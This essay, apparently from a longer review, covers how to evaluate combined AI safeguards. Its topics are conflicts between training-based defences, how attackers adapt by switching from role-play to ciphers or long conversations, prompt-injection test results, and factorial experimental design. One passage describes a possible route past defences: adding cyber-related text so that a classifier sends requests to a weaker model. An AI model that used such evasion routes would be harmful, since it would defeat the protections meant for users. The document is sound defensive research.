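Safeguards that work by training all change the same model weights, so a later one can damage an earlier one even if they address different risks. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Szyller and Asokan, 2022) studied this in small image classifiers. One safeguard was a watermark, which helps owners prove that a copied model is theirs. It is embedded by training the model to memorise unusual labels for about a hundred strange images. The other was differentially private training, which protects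 the people in the training data by limiting how much the model can learn from any single example. That limit makes the watermark images hard to memorise, and combining the two safeguards weakened the watermark substantially on all three datasets. Adjusting the settings did not produce a model in which both worked well.

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) defines two safeguards as conflicting if combining them makes one ineffective, and as aligned if each leaves the other's protection intact or strengthens it. A later safeguard can cause a conflict by removing something that an earlier one relies on, as when robustness training suppresses the odd associations that make up a watermark, or by overriding the earlier one's changes. In tests on classifiers, checking for these two causes predicted the outcome of 30 new combinations with 86% balanced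 accuracy, compared with 36% for assuming that safeguards conflict only if they act at the same stage of development.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, ran a similar study on language models. They applied six training methods in ordered pairs to six models, with two methods each for safety, privacy and fairness. Let R₀ be the risk that the first method targets before any of this training, R₁ the same risk after the first method, and R₂ the same risk after the second. The share of the first method's gain that the second reverses is

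(R₂ − R₁) / (R₀ − R₁).

A value of 1 means the whole gain is lost, and a negative value means the second method reduced the first risk further. Meng and colleagues counted a conflict whenever the second method reduced its own target risk but increased the first risk, and they found conflicts in 57 of 144 combinations.

In 26 of those 57 conflicts, the second method reversed less than a tenth of the earlier gain. Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these small effects could be due to chance. The clearest pattern involves adversarial training, which teaches a model to stay safe when its inputs are deliberately disturbed. When it followed either fairness method, it reversed between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain in all six models, and chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

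For other pairs of safeguards, the effect depended on the model. Negative preference optimisation, a method for making a model forget private data, reversed 70% of an earlier safety gain in a small Gemma model but increased the gain by 31% in a larger one.

Meng and colleagues also report that order matters. In the smallest Llama model, a method for forgetting private data reversed 31% of the gain from earlier safety training. When the safety training came second, it increased the privacy gain by 6%. These figures measure different risks, so they don't show which order produces the better model. To choose between the orders, a developer would have to compare both final models on safety and privacy.

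To look for a cause, Meng and colleagues examined activations in 11 of the combinations. In all eight where the first safeguard became less effective, the later training had pushed the activations against the direction of the earlier change, while in the other three it had pushed them in the same direction. The strength of the opposing push did not reliably predict the size of the loss. A very weak push accompanied the 70% loss in the small Gemma model, while a much stronger one accompanied a loss of under 5% in a Qwen model. The best evidence that opposing pushes cause the loss comes from six conflicting pairs in which Meng and colleagues penalised such pushes during the second round of training. The first safeguard then lost none of its effect, and the second kept at least 97% of its gain.

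Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, found a similar asymmetry without any further training. They identified the parts of a model's activations associated with different kinds of refusal, such as refusing deceptive requests or refusing sexual content. Removing the part for one kind often changed other kinds about as much as the targeted one, but removing the part for one of those other kinds could have little effect on the first. Overlap between two parts showed which kinds of refusal could affect each other, but it did not reliably predict how strongly. The effect tended to be larger when the removed part was closely tied to the model's final choice between refusing and complying. A developer could use these measurements to decide which pairs of safeguards to test together first, but would still need to run the tests.

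## Attackers who adjust to the safeguards in place

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the same guard model let through 3% of attempts under one attack and 19% under another. A real attacker can choose between attacks, and the most effective one may depend on which safeguards are running.

Let Y(z, a) be 1 if an attempt using attack a against configuration z ends in a harmful output, and 0 otherwise. The breach rate, B(z, a), is the average of Y(z, a) over many attempts. Let a(z) be the attack the attacker would settle on when facing z.

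### One filter, several effects

Suppose attackers know two methods, role-play and ciphers. A developer adds filter A, which recognises most role-play but can't read ciphers. The invented breach rates are:

| | Without filter A | With filter A |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 50% | 5% |
| Cipher | 30% | 30% |

Attackers do best with role-play when the filter is off and with ciphers when it is on. We write these best attacks as a(0) and a(1), where 0 means the filter is off and 1 means it is on.

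The fixed-attack effect is the fall in the breach rate when the attack stays the same, B(0, a) − B(1, a). It is 45 points for role-play and zero for the cipher. The adjusted-attack effect lets the attacker choose again after the filter arrives:

B(0, a(0)) − B(1, a(1)) = 50 − 30 = 20 points.

A test set of role-play prompts would therefore credit the filter with more than twice the benefit that remains once attackers have switched.

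If attackers always find the best attack available, the adjusted effect must lie between the two fixed ones:

B(0, a(1)) − B(1, a(1)) ≤ B(0, a(0)) − B(1, a(1)) ≤ B(0, a(0)) − B(1, a(0)).

Here the inequality is 0 ≤ 20 ≤ 45. Testing with prompts written before the filter existed overstates its effect, while testing with prompts written to beat it understates it. Real searches for attacks are imperfect, so measured rates can violate the inequality.

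### The direct effect and the attacker's response

Mediation analysis deals with treatments that work partly by changing some intermediate variable, the mediator. Here the mediator is the attack. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) defines a natural direct effect, in which the treatment changes while the mediator keeps the value it would have under one stated treatment. In the natural indirect effect, only the mediator changes. Measured as falls in the breach rate, the filter's total effect splits into

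[B(0, a(0)) − B(1, a(0))] + [B(1, a(0)) − B(1, a(1))] = 45 − 25 = 20.

The filter stops 45 points' worth of role-play, and attackers win back 25 by switching to ciphers. But the same total also splits into

[B(0, a(1)) − B(1, a(1))] + [B(0, a(0)) − B(0, a(1))] = 0 + 20 = 20.

On this account, the filter stops no attacks directly, and its whole benefit comes from pushing attackers to a weaker method. Both splits are valid. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) explains that the split is not unique when treatment and mediator interact, and they interact here because the filter works against only one of the two attacks.

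*Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) describes VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which gives the interaction its own terms. With role-play as the reference attack, one of the four terms is zero. The other three are 45 points for the filter's effect on role-play, 20 points because ciphers are a weaker attack even without the filter, and −45 points because ciphers escape the filter. The last term is probably the most useful to a developer, since it shows how much protection is lost because the filter does not read ciphers.

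In medicine, these splits rest on strong assumptions because nobody can observe a patient who takes a drug but keeps the blood pressure they would have had without it. Testers of AI safeguards have an easier task. They can save the prompts from an attack on one configuration and replay them on the other, which measures every term above. This works less well for attacks that unfold over a conversation, because the attacker's third message responds to the model's second answer, which may differ under a different stack. The tester then has to hold the attacker's method fixed and let the text vary.

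### Why the response belongs to the whole stack

Now add filter B, which catches ciphers well and role-play moderately, and a third attack, which spreads the request over a long and innocent-looking conversation:

| | Neither filter | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 50% | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| Cipher | 30% | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| Long conversation | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Best attack | Role-play, 50% | Cipher, 30% | Role-play, 20% | Long conversation, 15% |

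Attackers turn to long conversations only when both filters are on. They would use ciphers against A alone and stay with role-play against B alone. The switch to long conversations is a response to both filters together, so the question of how much of it A caused has no answer. A Shapley calculation would still divide the total adjusted fall of 35 points into 12.5 for A and 22.5 for B, but this split follows a rule for sharing credit and doesn't show how much each filter caused.

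The problem becomes practical when a developer runs a leave-one-out test with saved prompts:

| Prompts used in the test | Rise from removing A | Rise from removing B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompts from before either filter | 18 points | 3 points |
| Long conversations that beat the full stack | 0 | 0 |
| Best attack on each configuration | 5 points | 15 points |

Against attackers who adjust, filter B is worth three times as much as filter A, but the old role-play prompts make A look six times as valuable as B. Removing both filters would raise the breach rate from 15% to 50%, even though the long conversations make both look worthless.

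Replaying saved prompts shows the effect of removing a filter only while attackers keep sending the same prompts. To measure the effect after attackers adapt, the tester must search for attacks again on the stack without that filter. A stack of six safeguards needs seven searches with equal budgets, one on the full stack and one with each safeguard removed. Luck in the search can also distort the results, and it made the perturbation aggregator look harmful on Llama-2.

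Safeguards deployed together can also give attackers a route that no one intended. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes a classifier that passes cyber-related requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In a prompt-injection test on coding tasks, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach, but these were a selected group and may have been easier to handle.

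An attacker who discovered this could add cyber-related text to reach the weaker model. The best attack on Anthropic's injection defences would then depend on a classifier meant for another risk. The weakness didn't appear on a separate benchmark of saved attacks, where the success rate was 0.06% when the older model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did.

### Gemini under fixed and adaptive attacks

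Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) summarises some of the best-known evidence on how attackers adjust to safeguards, drawn from tests of several defences against prompt injection.

Some of the defences altered the prompt. In-context learning adds worked examples, spotlighting marks which text is untrusted, and paraphrasing rewrites that text. Other defences checked inputs or outputs, using a trained classifier, a filter for improbable text, or self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own behaviour. These baseline defences significantly reduced the success rate of basic attacks, but spotlighting and self-reflection became much less effective when an automated attacker learned to get around them.

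Google DeepMind also fine-tuned Gemini to carry on with the user's original request in a large set of scenarios containing injections generated by its automated attacker. This lowered the attack success rate without significantly harming normal performance. DeepMind still recommends adding external defences, because determined attackers may find new weaknesses. Measuring what the fine-tuning adds to those defences would require testing Gemini with neither, with each alone, and with both, using a new attack developed against each of the four configurations. A fixed set of injections would leave out any attacks devised in response to the combination.

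*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adversarial training stays brittle when its examples cover too few attack strategies. The study also compared the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive attack. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the adaptive average was 11.5 points higher. Some defences with low attack success rates under fixed attacks had rates as high as 50.0% under adaptive ones.

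These gaps measure how much attackers recover with the defence in place, which is the 25 points in the first split above. Measuring the effect of a defence also requires an adaptive attack on the undefended model, which *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) includes. The paper compares training that keeps a model's internal activations steady when an attack is added to the prompt with training that keeps its outputs steady. A separate attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, attacked each model.

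Attacks on undefended models succeeded nearly 100% of the time. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, training on outputs worked better against fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against training on outputs and 37.0% against training on activations. The two methods therefore lowered the adaptive attacker's success rate by roughly 43 and 63 percentage points, and a developer who chose by the fixed test would have picked the weaker defence. On a small Gemma model, both methods cut the success rate of fixed attacks to nearly zero, but neither withstood the adaptive attacker.

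Adaptation doesn't always succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's tool calls from outside the model. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, while a hand-written adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attacker would have kept the standard attack, so 4.2% is the better estimate of how often attacks would succeed, though a stronger search might raise it. The result is encouraging for defences of this type, because text that changes the model's behaviour doesn't change the rules.

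An attack can also defeat a safeguard it was not designed to evade. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), an attack tuned only to stop models from refusing succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts on one model and 47 of 50 on another. The detector blocked none of them. An attacker who also worked against the detector would be at least as strong, so the paper's claim covers only the detection of new unsafe inputs from people who are not adapting to the detector.

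### The same probes against a stronger attacker

The Fable 5.1 card gives results for one safeguard under two attackers. Gray Swan, a security company, trains an automated attacker for Anthropic's coding test and recently built a stronger version, with longer training on more varied attacks. The safeguard is the injection probes, which the Opus 5 card also tested. With extended thinking on, the success rates per attempt were:

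| | Older attacker: without → with probes | Fraction let through | Stronger attacker: without → with probes | Fraction let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 0.22 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 0.23 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% → 2.42% | 0.25 | 86.87% → 34.09% | 0.39 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% → 0.39% | 0.15 | 90.93% → 18.21% | 0.20 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% → 0.09% | 0.30 | 19.47% → 15.76% | 0.81 |

(The older attacker's figures for Opus 5 are higher than in the July card, probably because they now include requests that a classifier passed to Opus 4.8.)

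The probes' effect in points is much larger under the stronger attacker. On Opus 5 it grows from 2.3 points to 72.7, because there are many more successful attacks to stop. But the fraction of otherwise successful attacks that the probes stop falls, slightly or sharply depending on the model. On Sonnet 5 it falls from 70% under the older attacker to 19% under the stronger one. The fraction let through carried over fairly well from one model to another under a single attacker, but it can change a great deal when the attacker changes. With 200 tries per scenario, the stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in all 40 scenarios, with or without the probes.

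These are closer to fixed-attack effects for two attackers than to an adjusted effect. Gray Swan trained the older attacker on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, without retraining it against each stack. The browser test in the same card also uses saved attacks, originally generated against Opus 4.7. None of those attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with all safeguards on, but someone working directly against the current safeguards might still succeed.

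### Most misuse may not be optimised

Adaptive tests can be too pessimistic about how well safeguards work. Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive, because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment they are targeting, and repeated failures make them more likely to be detected.

Attackers can gain a lot from knowing which model they face. *False Floors* (2026) compared a fixed attack template with two adaptive attackers. One had to choose a single template for a whole pool of models and did no better than the fixed template, partly because that template was already the most successful in the collection. The other knew which model it was attacking, and its success rate was 10.35 points higher than the fixed template's, although the size of the gain depended heavily on how the results were averaged.

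Evidence from the open web also suggests little adaptation so far. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion pages a month. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or instructions telling AI agents to stay away. A few were attempts to steal data, but Google found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

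A fixed-attack effect is the right number for traffic like this, provided the test prompts resemble what people send. However, Google's search can't establish that sophisticated attacks are rare, because it began with well-known phrases that an attacker who had adapted to filters would avoid. The archive also leaves out most social media, and the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

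Developers now use both approaches. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes running simulated attacks with and without a defence to measure what the defence contributes. This is a fixed-attack test, but Google keeps the prompts current by adding newly discovered attacks and generated variants. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for exploits in OpenAI's browser agent before criminals use them.

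### Evidence for choosing between the two effects

If a share w of attempts comes from attackers who adjust, the average effect is

(1 − w) × fixed-attack effect + w × adjusted-attack effect.

With w at 5%, this gives 0.95 × 45 + 0.05 × 20 ≈ 44 points for filter A, close to the fixed-attack figure of 45. If that 5% of attempts accounts for half of the likely harm, weighting by harm gives 32.5 points. A developer therefore needs to know how much of the serious harm comes from people who adapt, as well as how many people adapt.

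A developer can check whether attackers have adjusted to a filter by running it on harmful attempts collected before its launch and on attempts from several weeks later. If it catches the same share of both, attackers have probably not adjusted. If it catches a smaller share of the later attempts, that suggests that attackers have adjusted or that different people are now attacking. The developer needs to find the later attempts by some means other than the filter, such as human review of a random sample. Otherwise the check will leave out the attempts that got past the filter, which matter most.

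What users do after a block also helps show which effect applies. The fixed-attack effect fits users who give up or resend the same words, while the adjusted effect fits those who reword the request until it works. Some attackers will move to an account with weaker safeguards, and they would then appear to have given up in the original account's records.

How well attackers can adjust also depends on their access. They have little chance to practise on a company tool with named users and a limit on failed requests, but plenty on a public interface that anyone can query thousands of times, especially if its error messages reveal which safeguard blocked the request. Where a single success could do severe damage, as with instructions for a nerve agent, the safeguard's effect after attackers adjust should guide the decision even if nearly all traffic is ordinary, because one patient attacker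 could cause that damage.

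## Factorial experiments on a test set

An adaptive test needs a new search for attacks on every configuration, and few evaluators have the resources for more than a handful of these searches. Replaying a saved set of prompts takes far fewer resources, so a tester can run the whole set through every configuration. Statisticians call this a factorial experiment. With fixed prompts, it measures only fixed-attack effects, but the tester can calculate all four effects defined earlier (stand-alone, leave-one-out, main and Shapley) and every interaction from one set of results.

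### Cells and contrasts

Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, put factorial experiments into the notation of potential outcomes. With k safeguards, each on or off, there are 2ᵏ configurations, or cells, and unit i has a potential outcome Yᵢ(z) in each cell z. A factorial effect compares one half of the cells with the other half. Give each cell a sign g(z), +1 for one half and −1 for the other, and the effect for unit i is

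(1/2ᵏ⁻¹) × Σ g(z)Yᵢ(z).

The filter's main effect uses a sign of +1 wherever the filter is on and −1 wherever it is off. Multiplying the filter's signs by the system prompt's signs, cell by cell, gives the signs for their interaction. Three safeguards have seven effects: three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction.

An invented example with realistic rates will serve for most of what follows. The model has safety fine-tuning throughout, and the tester varies a system prompt and an output filter:

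| Breach rate | Filter off | Filter on | Fall due to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt off | 3.00% | 1.75% | 1.25 points |
| System prompt on | 2.25% | 1.50% | 0.75 points |

The filter's main effect is a fall of 1.00 point. The interaction formula used so far gives 1.50 − 1.75 − 2.25 + 3.00 = +0.50 points, but Dasgupta and colleagues divide by two and would report 0.25. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026), Frank Yates added the division by two to the definition in 1935, partly so that adding the interaction to the main effect or subtracting it would give the separate effects. Here, the filter's separate effects are falls of 1.00 + 0.25 = 1.25 points without the system prompt and 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75 points with it.

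In an ordinary experiment, chance assigns each unit to one cell. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that putting the observed cell averages into the formula then gives an unbiased estimate. With r units in each cell and N in total, its variance is

(1/(4ᵏ⁻¹r)) × Σ S²(z) − S²(τ)/N,

where S²(z) is the variance of the outcomes in cell z and S²(τ) is the variance of the effect from one unit to the next. Nobody can estimate S²(τ) from such an experiment, because no unit ever appears in two cells. Analysts usually leave the term out and accept a standard error that is somewhat too large.

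### The same prompt in every cell

Each prompt can be tested with every combination of safeguards, whereas a patient can take only one combination of drugs. Comparing the combinations on the same prompts keeps differences in prompt difficulty from blurring the result. On a fixed test set, the remaining noise comes from the model's random sampling, inconsistent grading and, for safeguards that work by training, random variation between training runs.

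Suppose the tester runs each of n prompts m times in every cell, and let Ȳᵢ(z) be the share of prompt i's runs in cell z that end in a breach. Choose a weight w(z) for each cell to match the effect of interest. For the filter's effect with the system prompt on, the weights are +1 for the cell with only the system prompt, −1 for the cell with both safeguards, and 0 elsewhere. For the interaction they are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Each prompt then has a contrast

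Cᵢ = Σ w(z)Ȳᵢ(z).

The estimate is the average of the n contrasts, and its standard error is s/√n, where s is their standard deviation.

That standard error treats the prompts as a sample from a larger population of prompts like them. Its square has two parts. Let πᵢ(z) be the chance that a single run of prompt i in cell z ends in a breach, and V the variance, across prompts, of the contrast that unlimited runs would give. Then

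Var(C̄) = V/n + (1/(nm)) × Σ w(z)² E[πᵢ(z)(1 − πᵢ(z))].

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first part data noise and the second part prediction noise, and reports that prediction noise is typically larger. Repeating runs therefore often makes estimates much more precise. Adding new prompts reduces both kinds of noise, so it is better than repeating runs when good prompts are available. The paper also warns against giving each model a single error bar, because the noise in a comparison depends on which two models are compared. This also applies to comparisons between configurations.

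Many test sets contain several paraphrases of the same request. Their outcomes tend to be correlated, so treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. One of its checks, which would suit safeguards well, compares two batches of answers from the same model to see whether the pipeline reports a difference when the true effect is zero.

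Pairing helps most with an output filter, because the tester can save each answer and score it both before and after filtering. In the example, with the system prompt on, the filter changes the outcome for only 0.75% of prompts, so with 5,000 prompts the standard error of its effect is 0.12 points. With 5,000 different prompts in each cell, the standard error would be 0.27 points, and matching the paired precision would take about five times as many prompts per cell. Saved answers can't be reused to measure the system prompt's effect, because the system prompt changes the answer.

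### What an interaction costs

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives the cost for experiments without pairing. Take N runs, each with its own prompt, spread evenly over the four cells of a 2×2, and let σ² be the variance of a single outcome. The main effect compares one half of the runs with the other half, so its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

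The interaction adds and subtracts four cell averages, each from N/4 runs, so its variance is

4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N.

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large as the main effect's. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, it is a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting the interaction takes 4² = 16 times as many runs as detecting the main effect.

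In the breach-rate example, the interaction of 0.50 points is half the filter's main effect. An experiment has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of finding a result that is significant at the 5% level, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The average σ² over the four cells is 0.0208. Without pairing, the numbers of runs needed for 80% power are:

| Quantity | True size | Runs needed |
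|---|---|---|
| Filter's main effect | 1.00 point | 6,500 |
| Filter's effect with the system prompt on, using all four cells | 0.75 points | 20,500 |
| The same effect, running only the two cells it needs | 0.75 points | 10,200 |
| Interaction | 0.50 points | 104,000 |

A tester who stops at 6,500 runs has about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. In Gelman's simulation of this situation, the significant estimates were on average more than three times the true value. A tester who got a significant result would therefore report, on average, an interaction of about 1.7 points, which is larger than the filter's main effect.

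The factor of 16 holds only if the interaction is half as large as the main effect. If a treatment's effect is 10 in one group and 30 in the other, the interaction equals the main effect and takes four times the sample to detect. If the effects are 0 and 40, both take the same sample. Gelman is writing about medicine and psychology, where effects of 15 and 25 seem a reasonable default. Safeguards that block the same requests can easily interact more strongly than that. The filter in the first invented example lowered the breach rate by 28 points without fine-tuning and by 4 with it, so its interaction was 24 points and its main effect was 16. Detecting that interaction would take only about 1.8 times as many runs as detecting the main effect. Smaller interactions take more runs, and for a given σ², halving the interaction quadruples the sample needed. Montgomery, Peters and Little (2003),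 in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, give totals of 664, 2,656 and 10,624 participants for interactions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 standard deviations.

Pairing also reduces the sample size needed. Suppose the tester has the model answer each prompt once with the system prompt and once without it, then passes both answers through the filter. If the breaches that the filter stops in the two conditions are unrelated, detecting the 0.50-point interaction takes about 6,200 prompts, or 12,400 answers instead of 104,000 runs. It takes fewer prompts if the same ones tend to succeed in both conditions.

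### Leaving the interaction out

Faced with such numbers, many researchers fit a model with main effects only. The filter's estimated effect then becomes

effect without the system prompt + interaction × share of runs with the system prompt on.

The filter's average effect, measured as a fall in points, is 1.25 − 0.50 × share, where share is the fraction of runs that have the system prompt. The fall is 1.00 point if half of the runs have the system prompt and 1.15 points if a fifth do. If the product always has the system prompt, the filter's effect in the product is 0.75 points. The tester chooses the share when designing the experiment, usually for convenience, and it need not match any real deployment.

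Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, found 27 factorial experiments published in the top five economics journals between 2007 and 2017, 19 of which omitted interactions from their analysis. According to Muralidharan and colleagues' 2019 working paper, data were available for 15 of the 19. Once the analysis included the interactions, 29 of the 55 results that had been significant at the 5% level no longer were, and 26% of all estimates changed sign.

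Some of those borderline results would have lost significance even if every interaction had been zero and there had been no bias. With equal cells, including the interaction means that only half of the data is used to estimate a treatment's effect, which raises the standard error by a factor of about 1.4. But the interactions were often large enough to matter. Their median size was 0.07 standard deviations of the outcome, and 36% exceeded 0.1. Omitting an interaction that large at least doubles the rate of false positives in a typical experiment with 1,000 participants.

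A common compromise is to test the interaction first and drop it if it is not significant. Muralidharan and colleagues show that this is hardly better than ignoring the interaction from the start. Only 3.6% of the interactions in their reanalysis were significant at the 5% level, so this rule would have dropped the rest, including many that were merely hard to detect.

The baseline in their remedies has to be reversed for safeguards. They want the effect of each treatment against "business as usual", where nobody receives any of the treatments under study. This is the right baseline for a new school programme, because the villages start without one. For a chat model, the corresponding baseline is the model without any of the safeguards, which the developer doesn't run. For a deployed stack, the developer needs the "others on" baseline, which gives the leave-one-out effect.

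Muralidharan and colleagues also recommend leaving out the cell with both treatments if only the separate effects matter, and moving its participants to the other three cells. For two treatments of equal interest, the best split is about 42% with neither treatment and 29% with each one alone. An evaluator of safeguards doing the same would leave out the full stack, which is the one configuration that users encounter. A better design leaves out the unprotected model instead, and gives 42% of the runs to the full stack and 29% to each of the two stacks with one safeguard removed. With six safeguards, this design would need seven cells instead of the 64 in a full factorial.

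With data from all the cells, a regression can target the right effect directly. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, define a main effect for any weighting of the other factor's settings. Equal weights give the usual main effect, and putting all the weight on "on" gives the effect in the full stack. The choice comes down to how the analyst codes the variables, provided the regression includes the interaction:

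| Coding of the system prompt | What the filter's coefficient estimates | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for off, 1 for on | Effect with the system prompt off | −1.25 points |
| −½ for off, ½ for on | Main effect | −1.00 point |
| −1 for off, 0 for on | Effect with the system prompt on | −0.75 points |

Statistical software commonly codes such variables as 0 and 1, so an analyst who reads the filter's coefficient as its effect in the deployed stack would overstate that effect by two thirds.

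An average effect across settings is most misleading when the effect changes direction between them. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested each system prompt with and without worked examples of safe behaviour. The examples strengthened prompts that cast the model as a safe assistant but weakened prompts that defined safe answering as its task. The paper recommends adding examples only to the first kind.

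### A dispute since 1935

Statisticians have argued over interactions since Ronald Fisher and Yates developed factorial experiments for farm trials at Rothamsted, an English research station. Walwyn and colleagues recount that in 1935 Jerzy Neyman objected that experimenters want "simple effects", the effect of one factor with the other held at a stated level. A factorial experiment has little power to detect these and even less to detect interactions, and Neyman called it "rather a poor experiment". Yates replied that nobody had claimed main effects and simple effects were the same, and that only a factorial experiment could reveal an interaction. Two years later he wrote that an experimenter is "merely emulating the tactics of an ostrich" by varying one factor and guessing at the rest.

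Medicine later took up the design for a different reason. In 1978 Richard Peto promoted it as a way to get "two independent answers for the price of one". The ISIS-2 trial gave 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks a clot-dissolving drug, aspirin, both or neither, and used all of them to test each drug. This is a sound way to estimate what each drug does alone only if the drugs don't interact. British trialists came to believe that any factorial trial required treatments that don't interact. Walwyn and colleagues argue that this requirement applies only to trials like ISIS-2.

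Part of the disagreement was about how to scale the interaction. Fisher wrote that a factorial experiment measures interactions as precisely as main effects, while Gelman finds a standard error twice as large. Both are right, because Yates's definition includes a factor of one half that Gelman's omits. This factor halves both the interaction and its standard error, so the significance test is unchanged. If the interaction is as large as the main effect on Yates's definition, the first safeguard has no effect at one setting of the second safeguard and twice its average effect at the other.

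Walwyn and colleagues reanalyse a trial that sent text messages to people trying to give up smoking. One set of messages was meant to increase their capability to stop, and the other their opportunity. After a month, 41% of those who got neither set had not smoked for a week, compared with 43% with either set alone and 31% with both. The main effect of each set is −5 points, which makes both look mildly harmful. But each set alone was associated with a small, non-significant gain, and the harm appeared only when people got both. Litvak found a similar pattern with two security instructions for an email agent.

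Neyman's argument is stronger for a stack that is already deployed. Yates could defend averages because farmers' practices varied and nobody knew which would prevail, but a developer knows which other safeguards are on. Yates's reply fits a team still choosing its safeguards, because testing each one while guessing which others will be used could miss the best combination.

### Running only some of the cells

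Ten safeguards that can each be on or off have 1,024 configurations. A tester who doesn't want to run them all can use a fractional factorial design, which includes only a chosen subset. Walwyn and colleagues describe ENACT, an online experiment with 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff. It tested six changes to the feedback that hospitals receive about their performance, using 32 of the 64 possible combinations.

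The drawback is that some effects become impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. In ENACT, each three-way interaction was aliased with another three-way interaction, while main effects and two-way interactions were aliased only with more complicated interactions. Main effects and two-way interactions can therefore still be estimated if those more complicated interactions are close to zero.

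With only three safeguards, a half fraction is much riskier. In the eight-configuration example from earlier, take the four cells in which an even number of safeguards is off: fine-tuning alone (breach rate 0.100), the filter alone (0.080), the system prompt alone (0.320) and the full stack (0.016). The system prompt is on in two of these and off in two, so its estimated main effect is

(0.100 + 0.080)/2 − (0.320 + 0.016)/2 = 0.090 − 0.168 = −0.078.

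The prompt lowers the breach rate in every stack, by 3.0 points on average, but the four cells make it appear to raise the rate by 7.8 points. This happens because its main effect is aliased with the interaction between fine-tuning and the filter, the largest interaction in the example. On the logarithmic scale these safeguards don't interact, so the same four cells correctly show that the prompt lets through 80% of breaches. A fractional design is therefore safest on the scale where the tester expects the least interaction.

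Half fractions like these have another drawback for anyone deciding what to remove. The half that contains the full stack includes only stacks with an even number of safeguards off. It therefore has no stack with exactly one safeguard missing, and so no direct comparison for any leave-one-out effect. Half fractions are suited to screening many candidate safeguards, with direct tests of the finalists afterwards.

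### Fine-tunes and training runs

Switching a filter on or off takes seconds, whereas safety fine-tuning means training another model. The natural solution is a split-plot design, which was first used in farm experiments where some treatments could only go on a whole field and others could vary from strip to strip. Each trained model corresponds to a field, and the tester varies the safeguards that are quick to change, such as filters, on each model.

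*Reconciling design-based and model-based causal inferences for split-plot experiments* (Zhao and Ding, 2021) gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers assigned 14 mice to different levels of fatty acids and, within each mouse, randomly altered a gene in some neurons. The comparison of fatty acid levels rested on 14 mice, no matter how many neurons the researchers measured. Zhao and Ding split the variance into a part from assigning whole groups and a part from assigning units within them, and recommend standard errors clustered by group.

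Before applying this to fine-tuning, the tester has to decide whether "off" means the original model or a model that had the same amount of training on something unrelated to safety. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025), a study of defences that reduce one risk and increase another, used the second kind of control in four cases by fine-tuning the original models on maths problems. This control separates the effect of safety training from the effect of further training in general.

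Suppose a developer trains R models on safety data and R on unrelated data, and the breach rates of models trained the same way have a standard deviation of τ. The variance of the estimated fine-tuning effect can't fall below 2τ²/R, however many prompts the developer runs. If τ is 0.5 points and R is 1, the standard error is at least 0.7 points. Detecting a 1-point effect with 80% power would take at least four models of each kind. With one of each, the developer can't estimate τ, and so can't tell the effect of the safety data from random variation between training runs.

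Most of this noise does not affect the estimate of the filter's effect, because the tester compares the same model with the filter on and off. This comparison also makes the estimate of the interaction between the filter and fine-tuning more precise. That precision depends on how much the filter's effect varies between models trained in the same way, which may be far less than their breach rates vary.

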